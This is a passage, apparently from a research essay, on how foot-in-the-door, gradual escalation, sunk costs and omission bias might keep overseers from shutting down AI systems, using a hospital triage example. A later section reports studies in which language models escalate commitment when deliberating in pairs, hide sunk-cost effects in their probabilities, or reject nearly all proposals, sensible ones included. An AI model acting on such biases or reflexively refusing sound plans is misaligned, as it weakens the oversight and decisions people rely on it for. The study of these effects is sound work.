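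With the plain chatbot, 63% of participants agreed to fill in the questionnaire when it was the only request, and 77% agreed when a small request, for a rating, came first. With the human-like chatbot, the figures were 84% and 95%. After adjusting for age, gender and other differences, making the small request first multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.5.

But these figures leave out 22 people who declined to give a rating, whereas Freedman and Fraser kept such people in their results. The omission matters a lot because the experiment was so small. If chance had divided the participants evenly and all 22 had also refused the questionnaire, about 64% of everyone asked for a rating would have agreed to the questionnaire, compared with about 74% of those asked only for the questionnaire, and the small request would appear to have reduced compliance. If about eight of the 22 had agreed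 to the questionnaire, the small request would appear to have made no difference. The chatbot experiment is therefore weak evidence for a foot-in-the-door effect, although its result is compatible with one.

The effect of the human-like manner is easier to trust, because the increase from 63% to 84% compares two groups from which nobody was excluded for refusing a rating. It is also larger than the apparent effect of the small request. People might well be more willing to give permission to a system with a friendly manner, but this would apply to people new to the system too. Adam and colleagues had expected the foot-in-the-door effect to be stronger when the chatbot felt more like a person, but found no sign that it was. They took this to mean that people were trying to appear consistent to themselves rather than to the chatbot. With 153 participants, though, the experiment could easily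 have missed a moderate difference.

### Renewals and extensions

In all the experiments described here, the second request was larger than the first. People went from answering questions about soap to being asked to allow a two-hour home search, from signing a petition to displaying a billboard or donating, from answering 8 questions to answering 30, and from giving a star rating to completing a questionnaire. A request to extend an AI system's approval follows this pattern, unlike a request to renew it.

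It is reasonable to infer from self-perception theory that the effect should also apply to renewals. If a small yes changes the manager's self-image enough to help with a bigger request, it should help at least as much with another small one. These experiments didn't test this, and testing it would have been difficult because experimenters choose first requests that most people accept without any preparation, which leaves little room for an earlier yes to raise the acceptance rate.

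A renewal after a bad incident report is harder to classify. The powers are the same, but the manager is now accepting a greater risk, so in one sense the request has grown. In the experiments, however, a larger request took more time or effort from the person who agreed to it, or imposed on them more. A hospital manager who approves a risky system endangers patients, and may suffer no inconvenience herself until something goes wrong. The experiments did not test whether people respond to growing risk to others as they do to growing inconvenience for themselves.

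Even decisions to extend a system's powers only partly resemble these experiments. The participants usually had to answer on the spot, about something that didn't matter much to them. Adam and colleagues expected the technique to work in their experiment partly because the task was routine and a mistake would do little harm. A manager deciding whether software may send patients away without a nurse's confirmation has time to think and can consult colleagues. She has also watched the software work with fewer powers, so she has evidence that the residents in the billboard study didn't have. If she grants the extension more readily than a manager who is asked for the same powers on the first day, most of the difference may come from what she has learned about the software. An experiment could separate this learning from the effect of having agreed before by giving both managers the same record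 and telling only one of them that she had approved the earlier version with fewer powers.

With these reservations, the evidence therefore covers extensions but not renewals. However, a manager who refuses an extension leaves the system running with its old powers. If the foot-in-the-door effect does sway her, its direct result is to give the system more scope than it should have. It would influence a shutdown decision only if she had to choose between a system with more scope and no system, as might happen if the vendor stopped supporting the old version and offered a more autonomous one in its place.

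A fault can do more harm after an extension, so the manager should then lower her threshold for stopping the system. The foot-in-the-door experiments don't show whether she would. They measured whether people who had agreed to one request would agree to something more, not whether they would withdraw a permission they had already given.

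## Series of small steps

A long series of requests may work differently from one small request followed by a big one. In Freedman and Fraser's experiments, the difference between a three-inch sign and a billboard was obvious. If a vendor instead asks a hospital manager for fifteen extensions, each only slightly larger than the last, each request may be too similar to the one she has just granted for her to justify refusing it. She could end up approving powers she would have rejected if the vendor had asked for them all at once.

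### Milgram's thirty switches

The best-known example comes from the experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale. Members of the public volunteered for what they believed was a study of learning. Each acted as a "teacher" and tested a "learner", usually in another room, who was working with the experimenter. The experimenter told the teacher to give the learner an electric shock after each mistake, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches rose in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts, with labels that ran from a slight shock to "danger" and ended with a row of Xs. The shocks were fake, but the learner cried out as if they were real. In the standard version, 25 of 40 people went all the way to 450 volts.

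Stephen Gilbert argued in 1981 that the gradual increase in voltage was a cause of this obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, call his explanation a "multiple foot-in-the-door". The first shock does little more than signal a mistake. Someone who has given it has almost no reason to refuse the second, which is only 15 volts stronger, and the same is true of each later shock. The steps also shrink in relative terms, since the second shock doubles the voltage and the last raises it by about 3%. A teacher who refuses to give 210 volts has to explain, at least to himself, why 195 was acceptable.

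The voltage rose in even steps, but the learner's reactions changed less evenly. Packer (2008) pooled eight of Milgram's conditions and found that participants who stopped were most likely to do so at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. This fits Gilbert's argument, because people tended to stop where one step differed noticeably from the last. But the learner had also just withdrawn his consent, which would have been a good reason to stop whether or not the voltage had risen gradually.

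### Starting at a high switch

A direct test of Gilbert's argument is to ask some participants to give a strong shock straight away. If the gradual increase matters, they should refuse more often than people who reach the same voltage one switch at a time.

Dolinski and Grzyb ran tests of this kind in Poland, with 150 volts as the strong shock. They published the first in 2016, and a year later wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated Gilbert's explanation empirically. Grzyb and Dolinski (2020) tested it again in two studies, reported in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience*. The explanation still has no clear experimental support.

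Experiments like these could easily miss a moderate effect, though. For ethical reasons, recent versions of Milgram's procedure usually stop at the tenth switch, which is 150 volts, and nearly everyone gets that far. In Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, 36 of 40 people in the usual condition pressed all ten switches. Of another 40 people, who had first taught the learner the material, 31 did so, which was not a statistically significant difference. With groups of this size, obedience would have to fall from 90% to about 72% for the difference to be significant on a standard test.

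The Polish tests also stopped at 150 volts, leaving out the twenty higher switches, where gradual steps might matter most. Perhaps few people would give a stranger 450 volts as their first shock, but no researcher could ethically test this. The Polish results therefore make it doubtful that small steps are the main reason people reach 150 volts, but they do not show that small steps have no effect.

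### What else made people continue

Milgram varied his procedure many times, and the results show how much depended on things other than the size of the steps. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of his conditions, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went to 450 volts. The rate differed enormously between conditions:

| Condition | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switches while the participant reads out the words | 37 of 40 |
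| Standard version, with the learner audible from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves after giving instructions | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give conflicting instructions | 4 of 20 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

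Haslam and colleagues coded 14 features of Milgram's conditions and found that eight of them independently predicted obedience. The strongest predictor was whether the experimenter explicitly directed participants to increase the shocks. When he did, 49% continued to the maximum shock, compared with 12% when he let them choose the level. Milgram didn't vary the step size, so it was not among the 14 features, and the synthesis can't show how much the gradual increase contributed to obedience.

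Participants who chose the level themselves had the same thirty switches and could have climbed the panel in the same small steps, but only one in forty did. Small steps may make it easier to go along with someone who is pushing for more, but they don't seem to lead people to go higher without that pressure. This suggests that gradual extensions of an AI system's scope are more dangerous when a vendor or head of department keeps asking the overseer for them than when she decides the system's scope herself.

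A hospital manager never meets most of the patients whom the triage software ranks, and she presses no switch herself, so her position is closer to that of the participants in Milgram's experiments who read out the words while someone else gave the shocks. But the vendor has much less authority over her than the experimenter had over his participants, and he isn't beside her when she decides. She also has a month between decisions, rather than the moments that Milgram's participants had.

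Some of the apparent obedience in Milgram's experiments may have been reluctance to cause a scene. Grzyb and Dolinski's 2025 paper reports an analysis by Künstler (2024), which found that an average of about 55% of participants went to the end in conditions where stopping required starting a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with 11% in conditions where it did not. Grzyb told Sankowska-Nazarewicz, in *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, that he would like to try giving participants a red button to press if they wanted to stop. He expects that the vast majority would then have no problem stopping. However, participants in his earlier experiments had signed a form saying they could withdraw at any time, and few did.

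Fear of confrontation could keep a manager from shutting a system down, but it would affect her first review as much as her twelfth. If that fear explains most of Milgram's results, the results are weaker evidence that earlier approvals make stopping harder.

### Akerlof's model

In *Procrastination and Obedience*, the economist George Akerlof (1991) gives a more general account of how small steps can add up. He models people who repeatedly make the same kind of decision and lose a little each time, so that the total loss can become large. In the part on obedience, people dislike disobeying, and the salience of an action, meaning how strongly it weighs on someone at the moment of choice, depends on how far it departs from that person's previous actions. A leader who chooses the size of the steps well can therefore get people to do something extreme without ever asking for a step big enough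 to make them refuse.

Suppose the triage manager treats refusing an extension as equivalent to 3 units of harm, because she has to argue with the vendor and disappoint her colleagues. Each extension adds 2 units of expected harm to patients and brings negligible benefit. If she looks only at the latest extension, she compares 2 with 3 and approves it. She does the same at each later request, and after fifteen extensions the expected harm is 30. If the vendor had asked for all fifteen at once, she would have compared 30 with 3 and refused.

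She approves any increment below 3, so the vendor needs at least eleven equal requests to reach a total of 30. If it made six requests of 5 instead, she would refuse the first.

Whether the manager is making a mistake depends on whether one refusal would end the requests. If it would, she should refuse the first extension, accepting a loss of 3 to avoid a total loss of 30. If the vendor would keep asking anyway, refusing all fifteen requests would mean a loss of 45, and approving them would be the better choice. A rational manager might then approve the whole series but reject the same powers as a single package, because the package requires only one refusal. So responding differently to the series and the package isn't enough to show bias.

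Her mistake is clearer if she can withdraw all earlier extensions at any review for a one-off loss of 3. After the second extension the total harm is 4, so she should withdraw them. A manager who judges each request only against the previous month's position never compares the total harm with that loss, however high the total rises.

In the example, the manager's reluctance to refuse stays the same, since she compares 2 with 3 at every review, but the gap between what she has approved and what she should have approved grows by 2 each time. A long series of approvals can therefore lead to a very bad position even if the fifteenth has no more psychological influence than the first.

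This is history dependence if the manager compares the request with her own previous approval. A newcomer who has approved nothing might then look at all 30 units afresh and refuse to go on. It is not history dependence if the manager compares the request with the system's current powers, because a newcomer would start from the same point and make the same mistake. Akerlof's model refers to a person's own previous actions, which suggests that replacing the manager would help, but nobody could infer this from the fifteen approvals alone.

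After fifteen approvals, switching the system off would be the largest departure the manager could make from her previous actions. If people mainly notice departures, the downsides of shutdown would weigh on her more heavily than the accumulated risk of continuing. Akerlof adds that people tend to filter out information against the course they are on, which would make the risk even harder for her to see.

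In *Procrastination, Obedience, and Public Policy*, Anderson and Block (1995) reject the idea that salience makes people act irrationally. They argue that the standard economic model can readily explain Akerlof's examples, because rational people sometimes make mistakes when information is costly.

This objection has some force for overseers. If the manager examined the whole system last month, she may be sensible to check only what has changed since, because a full review takes days of staff time. She will then miss some accumulated risk without having made an error in deciding how much to check. The example of the vendor who always comes back also supports Anderson and Block, since approving every step can be rational for reasons unrelated to salience.

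But the cost of information can't justify checking only the latest change indefinitely. If a full review costs 5 and each extension adds 2 units of harm that she could remove, the review would pay for itself long before the fifteenth extension. Keeping a running total would cost almost nothing. Nor does costly information explain Milgram's results very well, because the panel showed every participant from the start where the switches led. (Participants may have misjudged how often the learner would make mistakes, or trusted that the experimenter would not let anyone come to harm.)

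An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by showing every manager the total risk at the top of the request form and checking that they can state it correctly afterwards. If managers who reached that total by small steps still approve more often than those who face it in one step, and refusing has the same consequences for both groups, ignorance can't explain the difference. Akerlof's illustrations, which include saving, crime, drug use and bureaucracy, don't provide this kind of evidence. His model shows how small steps could lead an overseer to make a mistake, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

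### Gradual erosion of standards

Milgram's participants had to act themselves, whereas overseers usually judge what someone or something else has done. *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) studied a task closer to an overseer's. Participants played auditors who decided whether to approve other people's estimates of how much money was in jars of coins. They were more likely to accept inflated estimates when the inflation had grown gradually than when it had jumped abruptly.

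This result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it, because Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies. If the result is sound, it would be good evidence that small steps affect reviewers. However, the auditors in the gradual condition had both watched the estimates drift and approved some of the earlier ones, and either experience could have made them more lenient.

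In four experiments on people's own misconduct, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017, *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*) found that participants were more likely to engage in severe corruption when the opportunity came abruptly than when it followed minor forms of corruption. This doesn't contradict Gino and Bazerman's result, because these participants were deciding whether to be corrupt themselves, not whether to tolerate someone else's corruption. But it does show that serious wrongdoing isn't always easier to reach gradually, perhaps because doing wrong once is less unpleasant than doing it repeatedly.

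The best-known account of eroding standards outside the laboratory is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan describes how engineers and managers repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design had not allowed for. After each safe return, they judged the damage to be an acceptable risk, and they came to see a warning sign as normal. She called this the normalization of deviance, and stressed that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's rules. Her account is detailed, but it covers one organisation and starts from a known disaster, so it can't show how often organisations accept small deviations without harm. Part of the change in standards may also have been ordinary learning that turned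 out to be wrong, since each safe flight was some evidence, if weak, that the seals could tolerate damage.

### Extensions and drifting renewals

The mechanism Gilbert and Akerlof describe fits extensions much better than renewals, because each extension becomes the starting point for the next request. Twelve renewals of a stable system leave it unchanged except for a longer record, so the manager has no accumulated change to overlook.

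The exception is a system whose performance slowly gets worse while its powers stay the same. Suppose the triage software gives a low priority to 20 gravely ill patients in January, and the number rises by 4 each month. A rise of 4 is well within ordinary monthly variation, so no report looks alarming beside the one before it. By December the number is 64. A manager who compared December with January would see the problem at once, but one who compared each month only with the month before might renew the software eleven times without noticing it. The shuttle launches were closer to this pattern than to a series of extensions, since each flight repeated a familiar decision with slightly more worrying evidence.

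A newcomer who read all twelve reports in an afternoon might notice the trend more easily than the manager who had read them a month apart. The manager's past approvals could be the cause, but so could the monthly spacing of the reports. To separate the two, an experiment would need a third group who read the reports month by month but approve nothing. If they missed the trend as often as the managers did, the approvals would not explain the difference.

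In principle, small steps could also make a system easier to withdraw. A manager who can't bring herself to shut it down all at once might find it easier to withdraw one extension a month. None of these experiments tested whether people accept gradual reductions as readily as gradual increases. If the system were causing serious harm, withdrawing it gradually would also leave patients exposed to some of that harm for months.

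## Escalation of commitment and sunk costs

If a triage manager has approved a system eleven times and then receives a bad report, shutting it down might look like admitting that she should have done so sooner. If she renews it to avoid that impression when its prospects no longer justify renewal, that is escalation of commitment. The sunk cost effect is a greater tendency to continue something because of the money, time or effort already spent on it. Sunk costs are one reason people escalate, but the two concepts have different implications for the manager.

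The sunk cost effect depends on what someone has already spent. It can occur without bad news, and it can affect a person who didn't approve the spending. Suppose the hospital paid $2 million to install the triage software. A manager who took over last week may be just as unwilling to write off that sum as her predecessor. Both would then be biased, but comparing them would not reveal the bias, because their past approvals would not be its cause. Escalation does require bad news, and in its classic form the decision-maker is also responsible for the earlier choice. Escalation is therefore the more direct way a manager's own approvals could make her reluctant to stop.

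### Staw's investment experiment

The psychologist Barry Staw introduced the concept of escalation in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment with 240 business students. Each played a financial executive at a company whose profits were falling. Half studied ten years of figures and gave $10 million of research money to one of two divisions. The other half read that a previous executive had made this choice.

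All the students then learned what had happened over the next five years. In some cases the chosen division had recovered while the other kept declining, and in the rest it was the other way round. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the divisions as they liked. Staw measured how much went to the division that had received the first investment:

| Who made the first choice | Later results | Average given to the same division |
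|---|---|---|
| The student | Bad | $13.1 million |
| The student | Good | $9.2 million |
| A previous executive | Bad | $9.4 million |
| A previous executive | Good | $8.4 million |

Students gave the most money to a choice when they had made it themselves and it was failing. Neither responsibility nor bad results had much effect alone. Escalation differs in this way from the foot-in-the-door effect, where agreeing to an earlier request is enough to make people more likely to agree to a later one.

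The task had no correct answer, since a struggling division may need money more than a healthy one. But the students who had chosen the division saw the same figures as those who had inherited it, so the gap between $13.1 million and $9.4 million appears to come from having made the choice.

Preference could also explain the gap. Students who picked a division presumably thought it was the better one, while some of those who inherited the choice would have picked the other. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argue that this difference drives the responsibility effect. If they are right, a new triage manager who would also have bought the software may persist with it as long as her predecessor.

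### Attempts to repeat it

Staw's result has not replicated reliably. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) gave 365 people a Polish translation of his task. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing well, and who had made the first choice had no detectable effect.

Białek and colleagues' sample was about 50% larger than Staw's, but with roughly 90 people in each condition, comparing the two groups that received bad news would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. They also left out a step in which Staw asked the responsible students to justify their first choice in writing. That step may matter if escalation comes from defending a decision, and a manager who writes up her reasons for every renewal is closer to Staw's students than to the Polish participants.

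Singer and Singer (1986) reran only the condition in which people were responsible for a choice that had gone badly, and saw no escalation. Depending on their personality, participants either cut the failing division's share or split the money about evenly. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. FORRT's catalogue entry on his experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists the Polish study as a failure and a 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. Results from related experiments also differ. According to Białek and colleagues, one found escalation in German participants but not in Chinese ones.

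Responsibility for earlier approvals therefore doesn't necessarily make a manager persist. It may do so under some conditions, but researchers haven't established which ones.

### Money already spent

In the best-known sunk cost experiment, from *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company. One group read that they had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar can't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor started selling a similar plane that was faster and much cheaper to run. Of the 48 students in this group, 41 (85%) said they should spend the last 10% of the money to finish their plane. A second group read about the same competitor but had spent nothing on such a plane, and an employee was proposing to develop one with the last $1 million of the research budget. Only 10 of the 60 students in this group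 (17%) agreed.

Other students read about "Acme Airlines" in the third person, with no imagined role in the company. Of these, 64% approved the last payment when Acme had already spent most of the money, and 5% approved the project when Acme had spent nothing. The gap is about 58 percentage points before rounding, not much smaller than the 69 or so among students who imagined being president. People thus seem willing to honour a sunk cost even if somebody else incurred it. This is the main reason to expect a newcomer at the hospital to care about the $2 million.

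Earlier spending also made students more optimistic. In a separate group given the same two stories, students whose story included earlier spending put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% for those whose story didn't. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether the optimism led people to continue or followed from the decision to continue. In either case, a manager could apply the right stopping threshold and still renew a faulty system, because the hospital's spending had made her think a fault was less likely.

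Imaginary money may exaggerate the sunk cost effect. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) gave the same people hypothetical stories and a task in which they actually made investments, and found the usual effect in the stories but a reverse effect in the task. However, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) replicated the sunk cost effect.

### What kind of decision a renewal is

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014), a meta-analysis of 98 results, found clear evidence of a sunk cost effect, and its size depended on the kind of decision. A utilization decision is about whether or how much to use something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket. A progress decision is about whether to put more money into an unfinished project, such as building a plane.

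Renewing triage software under a prepaid licence is a utilization decision, because the hospital spends nothing more and the benefits arrive as the nurses use the software. A renewal that triggers another annual fee is partly a progress decision, although the benefits still don't depend on completing anything. An extension that requires months of work before the software can do its new job is much more like the plane.

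The difference matters because, in utilization decisions, Roth and colleagues found that the effect weakens with time. A field experiment by Arkes and Blumer had the same pattern. They sold theatre season tickets at the full price of $15 or at a random discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average and the others about 3.3. In the second half, price made no significant difference. (The evidence for the early difference is also fairly weak, since it was significant only on one-tailed tests and the analysis of the whole season found no significant effect of price.)

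If the same is true of software, the installation cost should matter most at the first few reviews and very little by the twelfth, so any reluctance it causes should shrink with each approval rather than grow. The pattern could differ for progress decisions. In an experiment by Garland (1990), people became steadily more willing to fund a project as the share of its budget already spent rose.

The sunk cost is the hospital's money, not the manager's approval. Signing a renewal may require only the time she spends on the review. A cheap system approved eleven times could therefore have a much smaller sunk cost than a very expensive system approved once. Training in economics would probably not protect her from the sunk cost effect. Arkes and Blumer found that students who had just studied sunk costs in an economics course did no better on one of their problems than students who had never taken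 such a course, and Roth and colleagues also found no reduction in the effect among people familiar with economic decisions.

### Bad news at one review after another

Staw's students made one further decision after a single piece of bad news, but a manager may get several bad reports in a row. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* (Jackson, Howes and colleagues, 2018) extended the radar-proof plane story to cover repeated bad news. After an initial investment, 110 students learned that the project was still unfinished and needed more money, and chose whether to continue or abandon it. Those who continued faced the same choice again, up to four times in all.

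The estimated proportion of students who continued fell from about 98% at the first of these decisions to 68% at the fourth. Those who continued also invested less, going from about a quarter of the way up the available range at first to almost the minimum by the end. Their confidence in their decisions fell as well.

Earlier experiments found different patterns. When Staw and Fox (1977) asked people to make three decisions, they invested heavily after the first bad news, cut back at the second decision and invested more again at the third. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment with ten decisions in which people escalated at first and then cut back.

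None of this supports the idea that reluctance to stop grows steadily with the number of approvals. However, each new decision in these experiments came with more bad news, which is a good reason to become less willing to continue. The experiments didn't test managers who receive one alarming report after eleven clean months. Jackson and colleagues also didn't test newcomers who took over the project at the fourth decision. If 68% of newcomers had continued too, the students' own earlier investments would not explain why they persisted.

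### Why people persist, and what a successor would do

Sleesman and colleagues (2012) combined the results of more than 160 studies of escalation. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, people escalate more when they have already spent money or time, have relevant experience, feel confident, or are responsible for the first decision. They also escalate more when they expect to regret stopping, or when failure threatens their self-image or reputation. The researchers call this last factor ego threat, and it is one of the strongest predictors. Several explanations fit these findings, but they imply different outcomes if a new manager takes over a failing system.

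Staw attributed escalation to self-justification. Stopping would imply that the earlier choice was wrong, so people carry on in the hope that events will prove them right. Arkes and Blumer thought that people mainly want to avoid appearing wasteful, which can also discourage them from replacing something. In one of their scenarios, a printing company can buy a bankrupt competitor's press for only $10,000. Of the students asked, 77% would buy it if the company had just spent $200,000 on trucks, but only 53% would if the company had just spent that money on a new press of its own. In both versions, the competitor's press was faster and cheaper to run than the one the company had. A hospital manager might similarly reject a better triage system because the hospital had only just installed the current one.

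Loss framing comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses from a starting point. Each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss equals the square root of its size, and the hospital has lost 100 on the software. Stopping now makes that loss final, which feels like −10. Continuing offers an even chance of recovering everything, which feels like 0, or losing another 125, which brings the total loss to 225 and feels like −15. The average is −7.5, so continuing seems better even though it loses another 12.5 on average. A manager who ignored the past loss would see an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 125. If the pleasure of a gain also equals its square root, this feels slightly worse than stopping, so she would stop.

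A fourth possibility is that people like to finish things. The money spent on a project usually rises as it nears completion, so the two are easy to confuse in experiments. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied spending and nearness to completion separately and found that nearness to completion had a strong effect while the amount spent had little. This could affect a hospital that is still developing or installing a system, but not one whose system is already in daily use, because that system is no longer nearing completion.

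Persistence can improve a person's reputation. In experiments reported in *Staying the Course*, by Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, observers rated people who escalated their commitment as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money.

| Explanation | A successor who inherits a failing system |
|---|---|
| Self-justification | Should stop more readily, having no earlier choice to defend |
| Avoiding apparent waste | Should be about as reluctant, since stopping would look just as wasteful |
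| Loss framing | Should stop more readily if she counts losses from the day she arrived, but not if she counts from the purchase |
| Nearness to completion | Should be as reluctant as her predecessor |
| Reputation | Should stop more readily if people would blame her predecessor, but not if they admire anyone who perseveres |
| Preference for the chosen option | Should be as reluctant if she would have chosen the system herself |

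Self-justification would explain the gap between Staw's two groups after bad news, but the Polish replication found no such gap. The Acme story suggests that outsiders can also be reluctant to stop. Olivola (2018) found a similar effect outside business, with people more likely to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan studied a working organisation and found conditional support for the idea that escalation is reduced when a different person makes the later decisions.

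A successor may also have made mistakes elsewhere. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project affected later escalation differently from having abandoned a promising one. Two newcomers who had never approved the triage system might therefore differ in their willingness to keep it running because of decisions they had made at other hospitals.

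### When persistence is reasonable

Some of what looks like escalation may be sensible. Northcraft and Wolf (1984) made this objection to experiments in which people suffer small, continuing losses while they wait for something. Someone who has waited twenty minutes for a bus may be right to keep waiting, because every minute probably brings the bus closer. The time already spent is a sunk cost, but it is also evidence of when the bus will come. Waiting may likewise be worthwhile for an overseer because more evidence is coming.

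Finishing a bad project can also be reasonable. A project that costs $10 million and brings in $4 million is not worth starting, but once the company has spent $9 million, it should spend the last $1 million to get the $4 million. This makes the plane experiment harder to interpret. The group that had spent nothing was also asked for $1 million, but may have expected a plane that cost only $1 million to be a poor one. Arkes and Blumer tested this by raising the cost to $10 million, and again only 10 of 60 students agreed. But those students would have had to pay ten times as much for their plane as the students who were finishing one. Neither comparison offered both groups the same plane for the same remaining cost, so the 85% who wanted to finish may include some who thought $1 million was a fair price for it.

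If the reputational explanation is right and colleagues trust people who persevere, a manager may serve her own interests by renewing a system that is bad for patients. Explaining sunk costs to her would change nothing, because she would not be miscalculating. The hospital would have to change how it judges managers who shut systems down.

### Language models as reviewers

A hospital could also ask a language model to read the monthly reports and recommend whether to continue. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested whether such models escalate commitment, using 6,500 trials of o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

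In 2,000 trials, the model did Staw's task alone and showed no escalation. After bad results, it gave the original division $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had made the first choice itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After good results, the figures were $14.41 million and $14.19 million. Responsibility for a failing choice thus slightly reduced the amount it gave, the reverse of Staw's finding. The task may have been in the model's training data, though, since the experiment is famous and the new version kept details such as the original dates.

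In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. It never endorsed his plan to put more money into a failing division. Barkett and colleagues also report that after bad results, it supported a plan to move money to the other division in only 12.6% of trials. The model may therefore have been rejecting almost all proposals, including sensible ones, rather than showing good judgement. Anyone relying on it to review an AI system would need to know whether it could recognise good reasons to act as well as bad ones.

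The results were very different when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals who had to decide together. A hospital that added a second model as a check on the first might therefore make escalation more likely, although a single set of 500 trials with one older model is not much evidence.

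The last 2,000 trials cast the model as an executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, his job was at risk, and he was going through a divorce while paying for a child's college education. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. This may be escalation, but the prompt also gave the character a financial interest in the division, so a model playing him faithfully might favour it even if he had never championed it. These trials are better evidence about the effect of giving a reviewer a role with a conflict of interest than about the effect of past approvals.

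*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model's final answer can hide a sunk cost effect. The study tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text, on the plane story and an edited version, each with and without money already spent. Jev chose not to invest in all 2,000 responses, whereas 85% of the students in 1985 had wanted to finish the plane.

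However, the average probability that Jev assigned to investing did change. In the original story, it rose from 1% when the company had spent nothing to between 6% and 7% when it had already spent money. In the edited version, it rose from 0% to just over 9%. This could affect decisions if software acts on the probabilities. Suppose a hospital automatically suspended a system whenever the model's probability of "stop" was above 95%, and otherwise left it running until a committee met. With averages like these, a system on which the hospital had spent nothing would be suspended immediately, while an equally bad one with a large installation cost would keep running until the committee met.

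Other models may behave differently. Imperatrice and colleagues cite one evaluation that found little sensitivity to sunk costs (He and Liu, 2025) and another that found effects whose strength and direction varied between models (Chen and colleagues, 2026). A hospital would have to test the model it planned to use. This would be far easier than testing human managers, because the hospital could give the model the same monthly report many times, with and without the list of past approvals, and compare its recommendations and probabilities.

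## Omission bias and status quo bias

A manager can be reluctant to shut down an AI system even if she never approved it and it cost the hospital very little. Shutting it down is an action, and omission bias makes harm from acting seem worse than equal harm from not acting. It is also a change, and status quo bias favors leaving things as they are. A newcomer could have both biases as strongly as a manager who has renewed the system eleven times.

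Omission bias and status quo bias are hard to tell apart because doing nothing usually leaves things as they are. But they favour different choices when the present state will end unless someone acts.

### When keeping things as they are takes an act

In experiments reported in *Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992), participants who had to act to keep the present state favoured giving it up. They showed no preference for the present state when both options required an act, but they still preferred inaction when both options led to something new. Ritov and Baron concluded that apparent attachment to the present state is largely reluctance to act.

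Other experiments suggest that both biases exist. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, describe work by Maurice Schweitzer, who found that people sometimes preferred the present state even when every option required an act. In their own later experiments, Baron and Ritov also found a status quo bias independent of omission bias.

For the triage manager, the direction of each bias depends on what happens if she does nothing:

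| Arrangement | If the manager does nothing | Omission bias favours | Status quo bias favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system runs until she stops it | It keeps running | Continuing | Continuing |
| Its permission lapses unless she renews it | It stops | Stopping | Continuing |
| An alarm has started an automatic shutdown that she can cancel | It stops | Stopping | Continuing |
| The system is already paused | It stays off | Staying off | Staying off |

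In the first and last arrangements, omission bias and status quo bias reinforce each other. A manager might leave a system running but, given the same evidence, refuse to restart an identical one that a colleague had paused. In the middle two, the biases conflict. Ritov and Baron's results suggest that reluctance to act would usually be stronger, so the system would stop.

The status quo isn't always obvious, however. If a technician paused the software an hour ago, the manager may still think of the running system as normal, but after three months without it she probably wouldn't.

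The arrangements also differ in ways unrelated to bias. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, argue that experimenters can rarely swap an act for an omission while holding everything else equal, particularly when the new act means overriding somebody else's decision. Overriding a colleague can weaken lines of authority, and the colleague's decision is some evidence that he knew something relevant. Similarly, a manager who lets an automatic shutdown go ahead instead of cancelling it may be treating the alarm as evidence of a fault, which is reasonable if the alarm is usually right.

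### How strong omission bias is

The classic experiments are in Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*. In one story, John, an amateur tennis player, is about to face a professional who is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. John wants his opponent to fall ill, and either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet while his opponent orders it. Of 57 students, 65% rated keeping quiet as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or says nothing, and 68% judged saying nothing less harshly.

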